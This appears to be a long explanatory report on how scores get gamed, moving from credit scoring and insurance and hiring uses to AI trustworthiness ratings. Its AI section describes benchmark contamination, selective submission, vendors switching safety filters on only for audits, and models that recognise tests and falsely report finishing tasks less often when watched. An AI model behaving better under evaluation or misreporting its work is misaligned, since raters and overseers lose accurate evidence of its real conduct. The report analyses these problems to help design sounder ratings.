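Falling house prices could also explain the errors, because they cause defaults and prices fell late in the period. Rajan and colleagues re-estimated the model with newer loans and added the change in each state's house prices after each loan was made. About half of the prediction error remained. That half may not all come from lost soft information, since lending changed in other ways too. But the errors were largest among borrowers with low scores and small down payments, for whom a loan officer's judgement had mattered most, and smaller for loans with full documentation. The same method had an average error close to zero when the researchers tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before the change.

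The published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), puts more emphasis on lenders' choices and their incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics even if unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower. Rating agencies used models of this kind to grade mortgage bonds, so the models' errors would have inflated bond ratings even without pressure on the agencies to be generous. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

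### Why higher stakes make a score less informative

Computer scientists and economists have since built general theories of gaming. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a game between a "Jury", which designs a rule for classifying people, and a "Contestant", who learns about the rule and can then alter the facts it uses, at a cost. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by the facts as they were before any alteration.

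Suppose a lender wants only borrowers whose unaltered score is at least 620, and every applicant is willing to buy up to 30 extra points. With a cutoff of 620, everyone who started at 590 or above gets a loan. If the lender raises the cutoff to 650, only those who started at 620 or above can reach it, so the lender gets the borrowers it wanted. But good borrowers who started below 650 must now buy points to get loans they already deserved. The solution is this simple only because everyone can game equally well. For gaming costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard to find, which means no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

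Borrowers differ in their ability to game credit scores. One applicant knows about rented accounts and can afford the fee, while an equally reliable applicant has never heard of them. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in how they would behave without a score and in how easily they can raise it. It shows that as the stakes rise, a score reveals more about people's ability to game it and less about their natural behaviour.

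A simplified case makes the effect visible. Let

score = quality + s × gaming ability

where s stands for the stakes. Quality and gaming ability are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The variance of the score is then 1 + s², and the share of it that comes from quality is 1/(1 + s²). The last column of the table also assumes that both traits follow a normal distribution, and gives the chance that the better of two randomly chosen borrowers has the higher score.

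| Stakes (s) | Share of variance due to quality | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 85% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 20% | 65% |

When little depends on the score, almost all the differences between borrowers' scores reflect quality, but at s = 1, half of them reflect skill at gaming. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's behaviour to more observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. If a landlord starts using a score that a bank already uses, borrowers have more reason to game it, and the bank may lose information even though it has changed nothing.

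### Why credit scores still ranked borrowers

A ranking that has lost half of its information can still be useful. At s = 1, the score still puts three out of four pairs in the right order, compared with two out of four for a coin toss. Gaming that raises everyone's score equally does not change the ranking. If every borrower gained 20 points, a score of 620 would indicate the same risk that 600 used to, and a lender could correct for this by raising its cutoff by 20 points.

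Credit scores also depend heavily on behaviour that is hard to fake. A borrower can rent someone else's credit history, but the surest way to show years of punctual payments on one's own loans is to make them. Someone who pays on time only to protect their score is still paying on time, which means that much of the effort borrowers put into their scores improves how they repay.

Even at the height of the subprime boom, the scores separated better borrowers from worse ones. In Bubb and Kaufman's data for 2003 to 2007, the base default rate was 23.2% at 620 and 15.3% at 660. The default rate jumped by 3.3 points at the 620 cutoff, so borrowers just above it defaulted more often than those just below, but the jump was less than half the difference in default rates between 620 and 660. Calibration failed more badly. Investors who thought they knew how often a given kind of borrower would default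 were wrong by a factor of two for loans made in 2004.

### Using the score less

A lender can reduce gaming by making it less rewarding. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a decision-maker can do better by committing to put less weight on manipulable data than seems warranted. This sacrifices some information, but people then distort the data less.

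To show this, suppose in the earlier example that the lender estimates a borrower's quality as b × score, and that the stakes equal this weight b. The score is then quality + b × gaming ability. If quality and gaming ability both average zero, the lender's average squared error is (1 − b)² + b⁴. The first term is the error from giving the score too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming.

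| Weight on the score (b) | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (the best commitment) | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (no commitment) | 0.32 |
| 1 (take the score at face value) | 1.00 |

Taking the score at face value is as bad as ignoring it. A lender that doesn't commit to a weight on the score, and instead fits the best weight to the data it sees, will end up at 0.68, where the weight produces the same amount of gaming as is already in the data. A lender that commits to a weight of 0.59 makes an error about 9% smaller.

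The commitment is hard to keep. Once borrowers expect a weight of 0.59, they game less, and the best weight for the improved data is 0.74. A lender that then switches to 0.74 will do better once, but borrowers will expect the higher weight next time and game more. A lender can more easily keep to a published rule, or a formula that a third party controls, than to a private commitment.

Fair Isaac used a similar remedy in FICO 08, which reduced the influence of authorised-user accounts without removing them. TransUnion told lenders at the launch that the new version materially reduced the effect of abused accounts on scores.

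However, partly fixing a gamed metric can lead to more gaming. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, by Gans and Kominers, analyses metrics used to set prices, such as the interest rate on a loan. If a metric mostly reflects gaming, lenders barely trust it, and faking a better score does little to lower a borrower's rate. Once the metric is somewhat cleaner, lenders trust it more and each faked point lowers the rate further, so gaming can increase. This doesn't happen if the metric only allocates a fixed number of places by rank. Authorised-user accounts were probably too minor to cause the problem in credit scoring. In the 2003 records, they raised their holders' scores by an average of only half a percentile.

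## How would an AI trustworthiness score be gamed?

An AI vendor can game a score more easily than a borrower can fake years of punctual payments, because the vendor builds the system that the rater tests, chooses which version to submit and can change the product the next day. Most of the evidence on how vendors do this comes from public rankings of AI models. These rankings mainly measure ability rather than honesty, but the same methods would work on a trustworthiness score.

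### Training on the test

Language models learn from huge collections of text that sometimes include test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. A developer may collect the test file from the web along with everything else, or collect a blog post that discusses the answers. Some developers include test questions on purpose to raise their scores. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), more than 16% of MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, was significantly contaminated for Meta's Llama 2.

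Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured the effect by comparing each model's answers to the original questions with its answers to paraphrases. A model that has memorised the test rather than learned the skill should do better on the original wording. Some paraphrases are harder for every model, so they subtracted the gap found in an uncontaminated model. They first tried the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on a leaked test. These models did about 19 percentage points better on the original questions, while models trained only on legitimate practice material showed no advantage.

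Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models on the original questions and again on the paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination was therefore either slight or similar across these models. They date from the period of Llama 2 and Llama 3, so this is weak evidence about current models. Deliberate cheating can still raise a model's rank. When Xiao and Cheng added the contaminated models to a ranking on mathematics problems, one of them fell 17 places once it was scored on paraphrases.

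Contamination that raises every score equally does more damage to a pass mark than to a ranking. Suppose a buyer accepts only systems that score at least 90%, and contamination adds ten points to every score. The order stays the same, but a system that would otherwise have scored 82% now passes.

### Submitting many versions

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

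Testing several versions of an AI and reporting only the best score can raise its rating even if all the versions are equally good, because every rating contains some luck. If the standard error is 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of contests instead of 50%.

The size of the gain in practice is disputed. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that a claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It adds that its policy, published in March 2024, lets any developer test several versions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates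 a gain of 32 to 56 points for 27 versions, depending on the evaluation set-up. That estimate comes from a sample of only 4,676 contests, which makes the ratings noisier and the gain larger, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem. Neither side of the original dispute was neutral, since LMArena runs the site and several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on it.

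LMArena's reply is reasonable for a website that collects votes every day, but it is less reassuring for a certificate, because a vendor that was lucky in one round of tests keeps the benefit until the next round.

Later work suggests that luck decides many rankings even without hidden versions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even assuming its developer had submitted only one version.

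Hidden versions matter for the larger gaps. A lead of about 1.64 standard errors passes the usual 5% test if the developer tried one version, but with 27 independent versions the threshold is about 2.9. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves less room for luck. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related versions were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. The top model on an older edition of the leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors. Whether that lead was convincing depends on how many versions its developer tried and how similar they were, which outsiders can't see.

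A buyer should also expect the winner's published score to be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that the top score was overstated by more than one percentage point on 7 of 14 benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, the data could not separate the leader from at least one other model.

Private testing also gives developers data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The result still suggests a risk for any rater whose customers can collect many past questions.

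### Testing one version and selling another

Singh and colleagues also point out that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the version it ranked was the one developers sold. A vendor could exploit such a gap through ordinary settings, without a secret model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, was much less reliable at low reasoning effort than at its highest setting. A vendor could submit the expensive setting for assessment and make the cheap one the default for customers.

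Suppose a strict safety filter reduces harmful answers from 2% to 0.2% but also blocks 5% of harmless requests. The vendor would have a similar incentive to turn the filter on for audits and off when customers complain. This resembles paying to be added to a stranger's credit card account, because whoever relies on the score sees a good record that belongs to something else. AI certificates are too new for anyone to know how often this happens.

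### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, even if the vendor neither intended this nor knows about it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that the most advanced systems are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. They cite the view of METR, an independent evaluator, that testing before release is no longer enough to hold developers accountable.

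Suppose a model falsely reports that it has finished 10% of its real tasks, but only 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the rater will measure a rate of:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.45%. The score improves by almost half, but customers get the same behaviour as before. Two equally dishonest models could also get different scores because one is better at spotting tests.

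An AI model that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour, so a rater has to measure both how often the model recognises tests and how its behaviour changes when it does. A lender doesn't have this problem, because it scores a borrower on real payments.

### A registry full of fake reviewers

The best-documented case of gaming an AI trust score comes from ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents on several blockchains. Agents from different companies have begun to buy small services from one another, and the registry is meant to help them judge agents they haven't dealt with before. Anyone can register an agent or review one without approval. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and review on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May, a total of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 reviews.

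A reviewer sends a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime", from a blockchain account called a wallet, and pays a small network fee. The registry rejects reviews of an agent from its registered owner or operator, but an owner can open another wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent, and on each blockchain at least 98.7% of reviews included no evidence of a payment or a task. The registry doesn't set a scale either. Some reviewers rated agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, while 730 entries recorded revenue.

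The registry's summary function takes a plain average, so one extreme number can outweigh any realistic number of honest reviews. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9. To reduce its average to zero, an attacker would need a single review of:

0 × 1,553 − 1,552 × 99.9 ≈ −155,000

The registry would accept that number. Its specification warns users not to average everyone's reviews and relies on outside services to filter the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such services had emerged yet.

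Capping each review at 100 would not help much. An agent with four reviews averaging 85 needs only two perfect reviews to reach 90, and the median agent needed one. The table gives the cost of that review and the results of a search for fake reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of lifting a score to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
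| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues looked for the fakes by tracing who first funded each reviewer's wallet and grouping wallets with a common source. Two strangers might receive their first funds from the same exchange, so a common source doesn't prove coordination. The method could also miss a careful attacker who funds each wallet separately. But some behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a perfect score to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets made no further transactions.

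The fake reviews didn't always raise scores. Among agents with reviews from both flagged and unflagged reviewers, removing the flagged reviews would lower the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raise it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Reviews that cited a payment were no more likely to be honest. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of them, the same share as among reviews with no evidence, because nobody checked whether the payment was real.

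Most of these tricks would not work on a supervised rater such as AIUC, which runs its own tests and knows who its customers are. The registry's figures therefore don't predict how much gaming such a rater would face, but they show what can happen to any information that a rater accepts without checking. A supervised rater would have the same weakness if it counted anonymous customer reviews or relied on unverified incident reports from vendors.

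The registry also shows that people will manipulate scores for very little money. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received only $0.70, which is still 259 times the cost of a fake review. Vendors would have much more reason to game a score that decided large contracts, and scores tend to become less informative as the stakes rise. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money by trusting the fake reviews.

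### Leaving a bad record behind

On a permissionless registry, the owner of an agent with a bad record can register a new agent within minutes. An American borrower who defaults can't easily start again under a new identity, because credit bureaus match records to names, addresses and Social Security numbers, and a missed payment generally stays on the file for seven years.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice. In each period, an agent handles money for its customers, and a better and longer record brings it more business. It can do the work and earn a fee, or take part of the money, ruin its reputation and start again. In the paper's main example, the fee is 6% of the money handled, and an agent that cheats can take 70%. An agent that handles $1,000 per period can earn $60 every period or steal $700 once.

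Whether the agent earns more by stealing or staying honest depends on how much it values future income. If $1 in the next period is worth $0.90 now, an endless series of $60 fees is worth 60/(1 − 0.9) = $600, which is less than the $700 from stealing. If it is worth $0.95, the fees are worth $1,200, so honesty pays more, as long as the agent can earn nothing after cheating. But if the agent could use a new identity to rebuild a business worth $600 in today's money, stealing would bring in $1,300 in total and pay more than honesty.

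A good reputation can make cheating more attractive. When stealing pays $700 and honesty pays $600, an agent gains an extra $100 by stealing, but an agent with ten times the business would gain an extra $1,000. Customers who choose the agent with the best record may therefore be choosing the one with the most to gain by stealing. A better reputation has the opposite effect on more patient agents, because they have more future income to lose.

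Gatta and colleagues also compare agents that must restart from nothing with agents that keep their identity and a damaged score. In their simulations, a forced restart generally deters cheating better. That result depends on how much the damage counts. In their model, one act of cheating lowers the score of an agent with a long record only slightly, as one bad review slightly lowers an average. Credit files discourage default because lenders give a serious default much more weight. An AI score with permanent identities would therefore need to give serious misconduct a large and lasting weight. The model uses illustrative numbers rather than data from real agents, so it doesn't show how common such cheating will be.

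Established AI vendors are easier to trace than anonymous agents, but their products change names often. A vendor could retire a system with a bad record and sell its successor as a new product. Ranking organisers can also lose track of old systems. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models on Chatbot Arena had dropped out of the contests, while the organisers listed only 47 as retired. LMArena has since said it will mark retired models. A rater can limit the problem by keeping a record for each developer as well as each version, but it should discount old incidents because the new version may be better.

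### What the defences cost

Secret tests are the obvious defence against contamination. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for language skills, keeps its questions private and publishes only a few examples. But outsiders then can't check the questions for errors like those in the airline customer-service tasks. Secrecy also makes it harder to explain a bad score to the vendor that received it.

Even secret test questions can leak over time. A rater that tests a model on the vendor's servers has to send the vendor its questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* warns that restricted tests can also reach new models indirectly, for example when a developer trains one model on another's answers.

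A rater can replace its questions regularly, but someone has to write and check the new ones, and scores become harder to compare over time. If a system's score drops from 90 to 85, the system may have become worse or the questions may have become harder. Repeating some old questions would help show which happened, but those are the questions most likely to have leaked.

Paraphrasing old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but a vendor can train on paraphrases too. Xiao and Cheng's method failed to detect this kind of contamination until they compared the paraphrases with newly written questions.

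Singh and colleagues recommend countering selective submission by publishing every result and limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time. Developers would lose some useful feedback on unfinished models. A less restrictive option is to retest the winning version on fresh questions and publish only the second result, which removes the benefit of luck but requires one more test. LMArena plans a similar rule that will label a score provisional until it has 2,000 new votes if the developer tests more than ten versions at once. A larger test also reduces luck, but halving the standard error takes about four times as many questions.

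To catch a vendor that sells a different configuration from the one it submitted, a rater can buy the product under another name and test it as an ordinary customer would. This also makes the test harder for a model to detect, provided the questions look like normal work. The rater would need to buy and test the product again for each common setting after each important update, so a product with three common settings and five important updates a year would need 15 rounds of testing.

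Incident records don't require artificial tests, but they depend on people reporting failures. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures like the one aviation has for accidents. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Where reporting is voluntary, someone has to inspect the vendors' logs. Inspection is expensive, and vendors and their customers may not want outsiders to read their conversations.

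For registries like ERC-8004, Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting only reviews with proof of a real transaction. This rule would exclude honest people who used a free service, and it would not stop an owner from paying their own agent through a second wallet, since the owner would get most of the money back.

Penalties work better if the agent has something to lose. Gatta and colleagues consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. The agent in the earlier example earns $60 per period and values the next period's income at 90% of this period's. A $200 deposit reduces its gain from stealing from $700 to $500. If tying up that money costs 3% per period, or $6, honest work is still worth 54/(1 − 0.9) = $540, which is more than the agent would gain by stealing. But the honest agent pays this cost every period, and in the model, honest agents put less effort into quality as the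 deposit grows. Small vendors would find large deposits hardest to afford.

Another approach limits how much fake reviewers can steal, without trying to identify them. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes that each agent set a limit on how much it trusts each agent it deals with. A payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller and can cover the amount. If honest agents trust a group of attackers with $20 in total, the attackers can put at most $20 of honest agents' money at risk at one time, even if they create 10,000 fake identities and vouch for one another without limit.

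Approving a typical payment on Ethereum would cost between $0.04 and $0.21. That is little for a large purchase but a lot in a market where many agents have earned less than a dollar. The system also needs an initial set of trusted agents, and newcomers must pay one of them to join as sellers. Someone has to choose the trusted agents, which brings back some of the supervision that a permissionless market is meant to avoid.

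## What happened when scores spread to insurance, hiring and supplier selection?

By the 1990s the national credit bureaus could sell the same record to an insurer or an employer as easily as to a lender. *FTC Report on Credit Scores in Insurance* (2007), a post on the law blog Credit Slips, called these uses "off-label", the term for prescribing a drug for an unapproved purpose. An off-label drug may work well, but someone has to test it on the new condition. Car insurers tested credit records against their own claims data, while employers mostly used the records without such a test.

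### From repayment to claims

Insurers had long considered a few credit facts, such as whether a homeowner had been bankrupt. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a Federal Trade Commission report to Congress, describes how they came to use much more credit information. Fair Isaac introduced the first modern credit-based insurance score in 1993, for home insurance, and one for car insurance in 1995.

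Model builders develop insurance scores from the same records and in the same way as credit scores, but to predict insurance claims instead of repayment. Many models predict the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums received. Premiums already reflect age and driving history, so if credit records help predict the loss ratio, they add information that those factors don't provide.

Competition then spread the practice. In the early 1990s the insurer Progressive began looking for safe drivers whom other companies were overcharging. Suppose an insurer charges every driver $1,000 a year, but half of them cost it $800 and the other half $1,200. A rival that can tell them apart offers to insure the first half for $900. The original insurer keeps the expensive drivers and loses $200 on each, so it has to raise its prices or learn to tell the drivers apart too.

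By 2007 the 15 largest car insurers all used credit-based scores. FICO estimates that about 95% of car insurers and 85% of home insurers now use them where the law allows, according to *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, a 2026 page by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners.

### The 2007 study

Congress ordered the FTC's study in 2003. Five insurers, which together had 27% of the car insurance market in 2000, supplied data on policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The FTC added race and ethnicity, largely from Social Security records, and sorted customers into ten equal groups by insurance score.

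After adjustment for age, driving history and other standard factors, the lowest-scoring tenth of drivers cost insurers 1.7 times as much as the highest-scoring tenth in claims for damage to other people's property, and 2.2 times as much for injuries to other people. The difference came mainly from more claims rather than larger ones. But the lowest tenth made 12 collision claims a year per 100 insured cars, so most of these drivers paid for the higher risk without making a collision claim that year.

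The FTC estimated that using the score would lower the predicted cost of claims for 59% of customers and raise it for 41%. The median increase was 16% and the median decrease was 13%. The FTC used predicted claims as a substitute for premiums because most of the premiums in its data probably predated the use of scores.

The effects differed greatly by race and ethnicity:

| Group | Median person's position among all scores | Change in predicted claims from using the score | Same change, with race, ethnicity and income controlled for |
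|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 23rd percentile | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanics | 32nd percentile | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Non-Hispanic whites | 54th percentile | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asians | 52nd percentile | −4.9% | −4.8% |

The last column measures how far the score was a proxy for race. If one racial group has lower scores and also files more claims for reasons unrelated to credit, a model that leaves out race will attribute part of that difference in claims to the score. The FTC therefore re-estimated the score's effect with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income in the model. For African Americans the increase fell from 10% to 8.9%, so about a ninth of it came from the score acting as a proxy. For Hispanics the share was about a sixth. The score also predicted claims within each group, so it was not only a proxy.

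Most of the extra cost remains even when the proxy effect is small. The FTC tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims equally well with smaller gaps between groups. When it built a model that controlled for race, ethnicity and income, the model used 13 of the original's 15 credit variables and produced almost the same gaps.

One of the five commissioners refused to endorse the report. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour (2007) objected that the insurers had provided the data voluntarily and had removed details that would have let the FTC verify it. The FTC could have compelled them to provide records, as it had with oil and drug companies. Harbour thought the true proxy effect might be larger.

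Harbour's objection weakens the estimates by race more than the link between scores and claims. The Texas Department of Insurance had found that link in data from six insurers, which she considered far more detailed. She also accepted that the scores may predict risk.

### Why prediction was not enough

Nobody has established why people with poor credit records make more claims. They may be less cautious in general, or distracted by money worries. They may drive more miles, or claim for small repairs that a richer driver would pay for. The FTC could test only one explanation, that people short of money neglect their cars. This is probably not the main reason, because the link was nearly as strong for new cars, which have had little time to deteriorate. Among the newest cars, the lowest-scoring tenth of drivers cost insurers 1.68 times as much as the highest-scoring tenth, compared with 1.81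 times among the oldest.

Insurers argued that they didn't need to explain why credit information predicts losses. A trade group quoted in Insurance Journal's *FTC Finds Use of Credit Helps Consumers, Insurer Group Says* (2007) called it "one of the best predictors of loss" and said regulators should therefore be comfortable with it. On this view, a fair price matches the expected cost, and banning a good predictor makes safe drivers subsidise risky ones.

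The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and other consumer groups replied that if a correlation were enough, insurers could set prices by hair colour. McCarty, an insurance regulator, made the same point to lawmakers by noting that life insurers used to set prices by race.

Sociologist Barbara Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) examines how lawmakers responded to insurers' use of credit scores, drawing on thousands of pages of documents and 28 hours of testimony, according to The Society Pages. Lawmakers objected when a score grouped people who had behaved irresponsibly with people who had been unlucky, and when the theories about why it worked implied charging people for things that weren't their fault. They did not object because the scores were mysterious. Some wanted exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse. Insurers learned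 to justify the scores by repeatedly telling lawmakers that a good credit record was a sign of personal responsibility.

The public draws similar distinctions. Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, surveyed 1,095 American adults. Although they were told that companies had found each type of data predictive, only 36% thought it fair for car insurers to use credit records or scores, compared with 68% for lenders. The pattern reversed for speeding tickets, with 75% saying it was fair for insurers to use them and 33% saying the same of lenders.

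Insurers also have a practical reason to find out why low scorers make more claims, though they tend to overlook it in their arguments. Without knowing why, they can't predict when the link will weaken. If low scorers make more claims mainly because they drive further, an insurer that starts to record mileage can drop the credit score and lose little. If the reason is that they are less cautious, the score will remain useful.

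### State limits in 2026

Most states don't let insurers use a credit-based score as the only reason to raise a premium or to deny, cancel or refuse to renew a policy. Many of these laws follow a model act that the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers, released in 2002. The act's July 2025 text also bars scores calculated from income, gender, address, ethnic group, religion, marital status or nationality (NCOIL, 2025).

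A few states go further. PropertyCasualty360's *Cities where residents have the worst credit* (2026) lists these bans:

- California and Massachusetts, for both car and home insurance
- Hawaii, for car insurance
- Maryland, for home insurance

The lists disagree about other states, partly because some count narrower restrictions as bans. R Street Institute's *Incoming insurance commissioner endorses premium-raising reforms* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, adds Michigan. In January 2024 NAIC also included Nevada, Oregon and Utah. According to the FTC's 2007 account, Oregon's law protected only existing customers, and Utah's barred only decisions based entirely on credit history.

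The use of credit scores to set insurance rates is still disputed, more than 30 years after the first insurance score. Washington State's insurance commissioner ordered a three-year ban in 2022, but a court overturned it. In April 2026, bills to ban the scores were pending in Iowa, New York, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other senators challenged six insurers over the practice, as Finkelstein (2026) reported in *Insurers under fire for using credit scores to set rates*. Georgia's newly elected insurance commissioner also wants a ban.

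### Credit checks on job applicants

More than half of employers check applicants' credit, according to OnLabor's *Credit Checks in Employment*. They see a report that lists accounts, payment history and bankruptcies, but not the credit score. Employers say the report indicates trustworthiness and the risk of fraud, but *Credit Checks in Employment* finds no clear evidence for this. An insurer can compare credit records with thousands of claims. Few employers have enough comparable workers to make a similar comparison with job performance, and it is harder to define a good employee than to record whether someone filed a claim.

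Critics argued that employer credit checks unfairly excluded minority applicants. Washington passed the first state law to restrict them in 2007, and ten states had such laws by 2016, according to *"No More Credit Score": Employer Credit Check Bans and Signal Substitution*.

Bartik and Nelson (2025) studied the effects of these laws in *Deleting a Signal*. The bans took effect at different times in different places and exempted some jobs, so the researchers could compare workers covered by a ban with similar workers who were not. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, lists two data sources: a national household survey that follows the same people over several months, and state unemployment insurance records.

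The bans lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points. Black workers who did find jobs were also more likely to lose them involuntarily. The earlier version put the fall in job-finding at 7 to 16 log points, which sounds much larger but is in a different unit. If 25% of job-seekers would otherwise have found work in a given period, a fall to 22% is 3 percentage points, or about 13 log points.

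Bartik and Nelson attribute the result to how much else an employer knows about applicants. Removing a piece of information tends to hurt the people for whom it was most precise compared with the employer's other information, even if their group does worse on that measure on average.

Suppose an employer hires only people who seem at least 60% likely to be reliable. Half of the 100 applicants from one group are reliable, but the employer can tell them apart only by their credit reports. Forty have clean reports, and 28 of those 40, or 70%, are reliable, so the employer hires all 40. If a law bars employers from using the reports, every applicant in the group looks 50% likely to be reliable, and the employer hires none of them. The employer hires applicants from another group either way, because it knows and trusts their former managers.

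Hiring Black applicants without credit reports led to more dismissals, which fits this account. This is indirect evidence that the reports were informative about these applicants, because removing uninformative reports should not have increased dismissals. It doesn't show that any particular employer interpreted the reports well.

*No More Credit Score* (Shoag 2016) found more mixed effects. Employment rose among residents of the areas with the lowest credit scores, as supporters of the bans had hoped. But employers began to ask for more education and experience, and outcomes became relatively worse for Black workers, people under 22 and people with mid-to-low credit scores. Both studies suggest that the bans hurt Black workers, whom they were partly meant to protect.

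### Scoring suppliers' security from outside

Companies also want to know how well their suppliers protect data, because an attacker who breaks into a supplier may reach its customers. Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell ratings of this risk. Bitsight scores companies from 250 to 900, a range similar to a credit score's, and SecurityScorecard grades them from A to F. Both check a company's systems over the internet, without needing its permission, for outdated software, badly configured servers and signs of infected computers. Buyers use the ratings to screen and monitor suppliers, and insurers use them to help decide which companies to cover against cyberattacks.

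Academic research supports the general idea that external measurements can help predict security breaches. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues built a model that used 258 external measurements of organisations' networks, and trained and tested it on more than 1,000 reported security incidents. It correctly flagged about 90% of the victims and wrongly flagged about 10% of other organisations.

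Those figures make the model seem more useful to a buyer than it is. If 2% of 1,000 suppliers suffer a breach in a year, the model flags 18 of those 20 suppliers and 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 flagged suppliers, or 16%, have a breach. That is about eight times the average rate, so the flags can help a buyer decide whom to question first. But if the buyer dropped every flagged supplier, most of the companies dropped would not have had a breach.

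The study tested the researchers' own model, not the commercial ratings. Members of the team also had commercial ties, having founded QuadMetrics, a start-up that FICO bought in 2016. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan reported in 2022 that Bitsight's ratings correlated with cyber incidents, but it worked with Bitsight on that study. There is therefore little independent evidence for the ratings that buyers use.

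Rated companies complained about errors. A rater has to work out which internet addresses belong to which company, and ownership records go out of date. A manufacturer might lose points for an infected computer at a subsidiary it sold last year, or for one on a guest network that can't reach the manufacturer's data.

In June 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, published principles for security ratings with the support of the raters Bitsight and SecurityScorecard. Under the principles, a rated company should be able to see its rating and the data behind a change, challenge mistakes and appeal. Raters should mark disputed ratings until they resolve the dispute, correct errors promptly, publish evidence that their methods work, and warn customers before changing those methods. The principles are voluntary and set no minimum accuracy. They make it easier for a company to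 remove a computer that isn't its own from its record, but a rating based on an accurate record could still predict breaches badly.

### Reusing one score for many AI products

An AI model's score would be even easier to reuse than a credit record, because thousands of products depend on a few models. A bank, a hospital and a law firm could all look up the same score, but they would face different kinds of failure. A model that is safer than another for the bank can be more dangerous for the hospital.

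Suppose a law firm uses a model for research. The model can't take any actions, and each fact it invents costs the firm $100 to find and correct. Suppose also that a shop uses a model to issue refunds, where an invented fact costs $1 but an unauthorised payment costs $1,000. The table compares two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an invented fact | 1% | 3% |
| Tasks where it exceeds its authority | 0.5% | 0.1% |
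| Expected loss per task, law firm | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Expected loss per task, shop | $5.01 | $1.03 |

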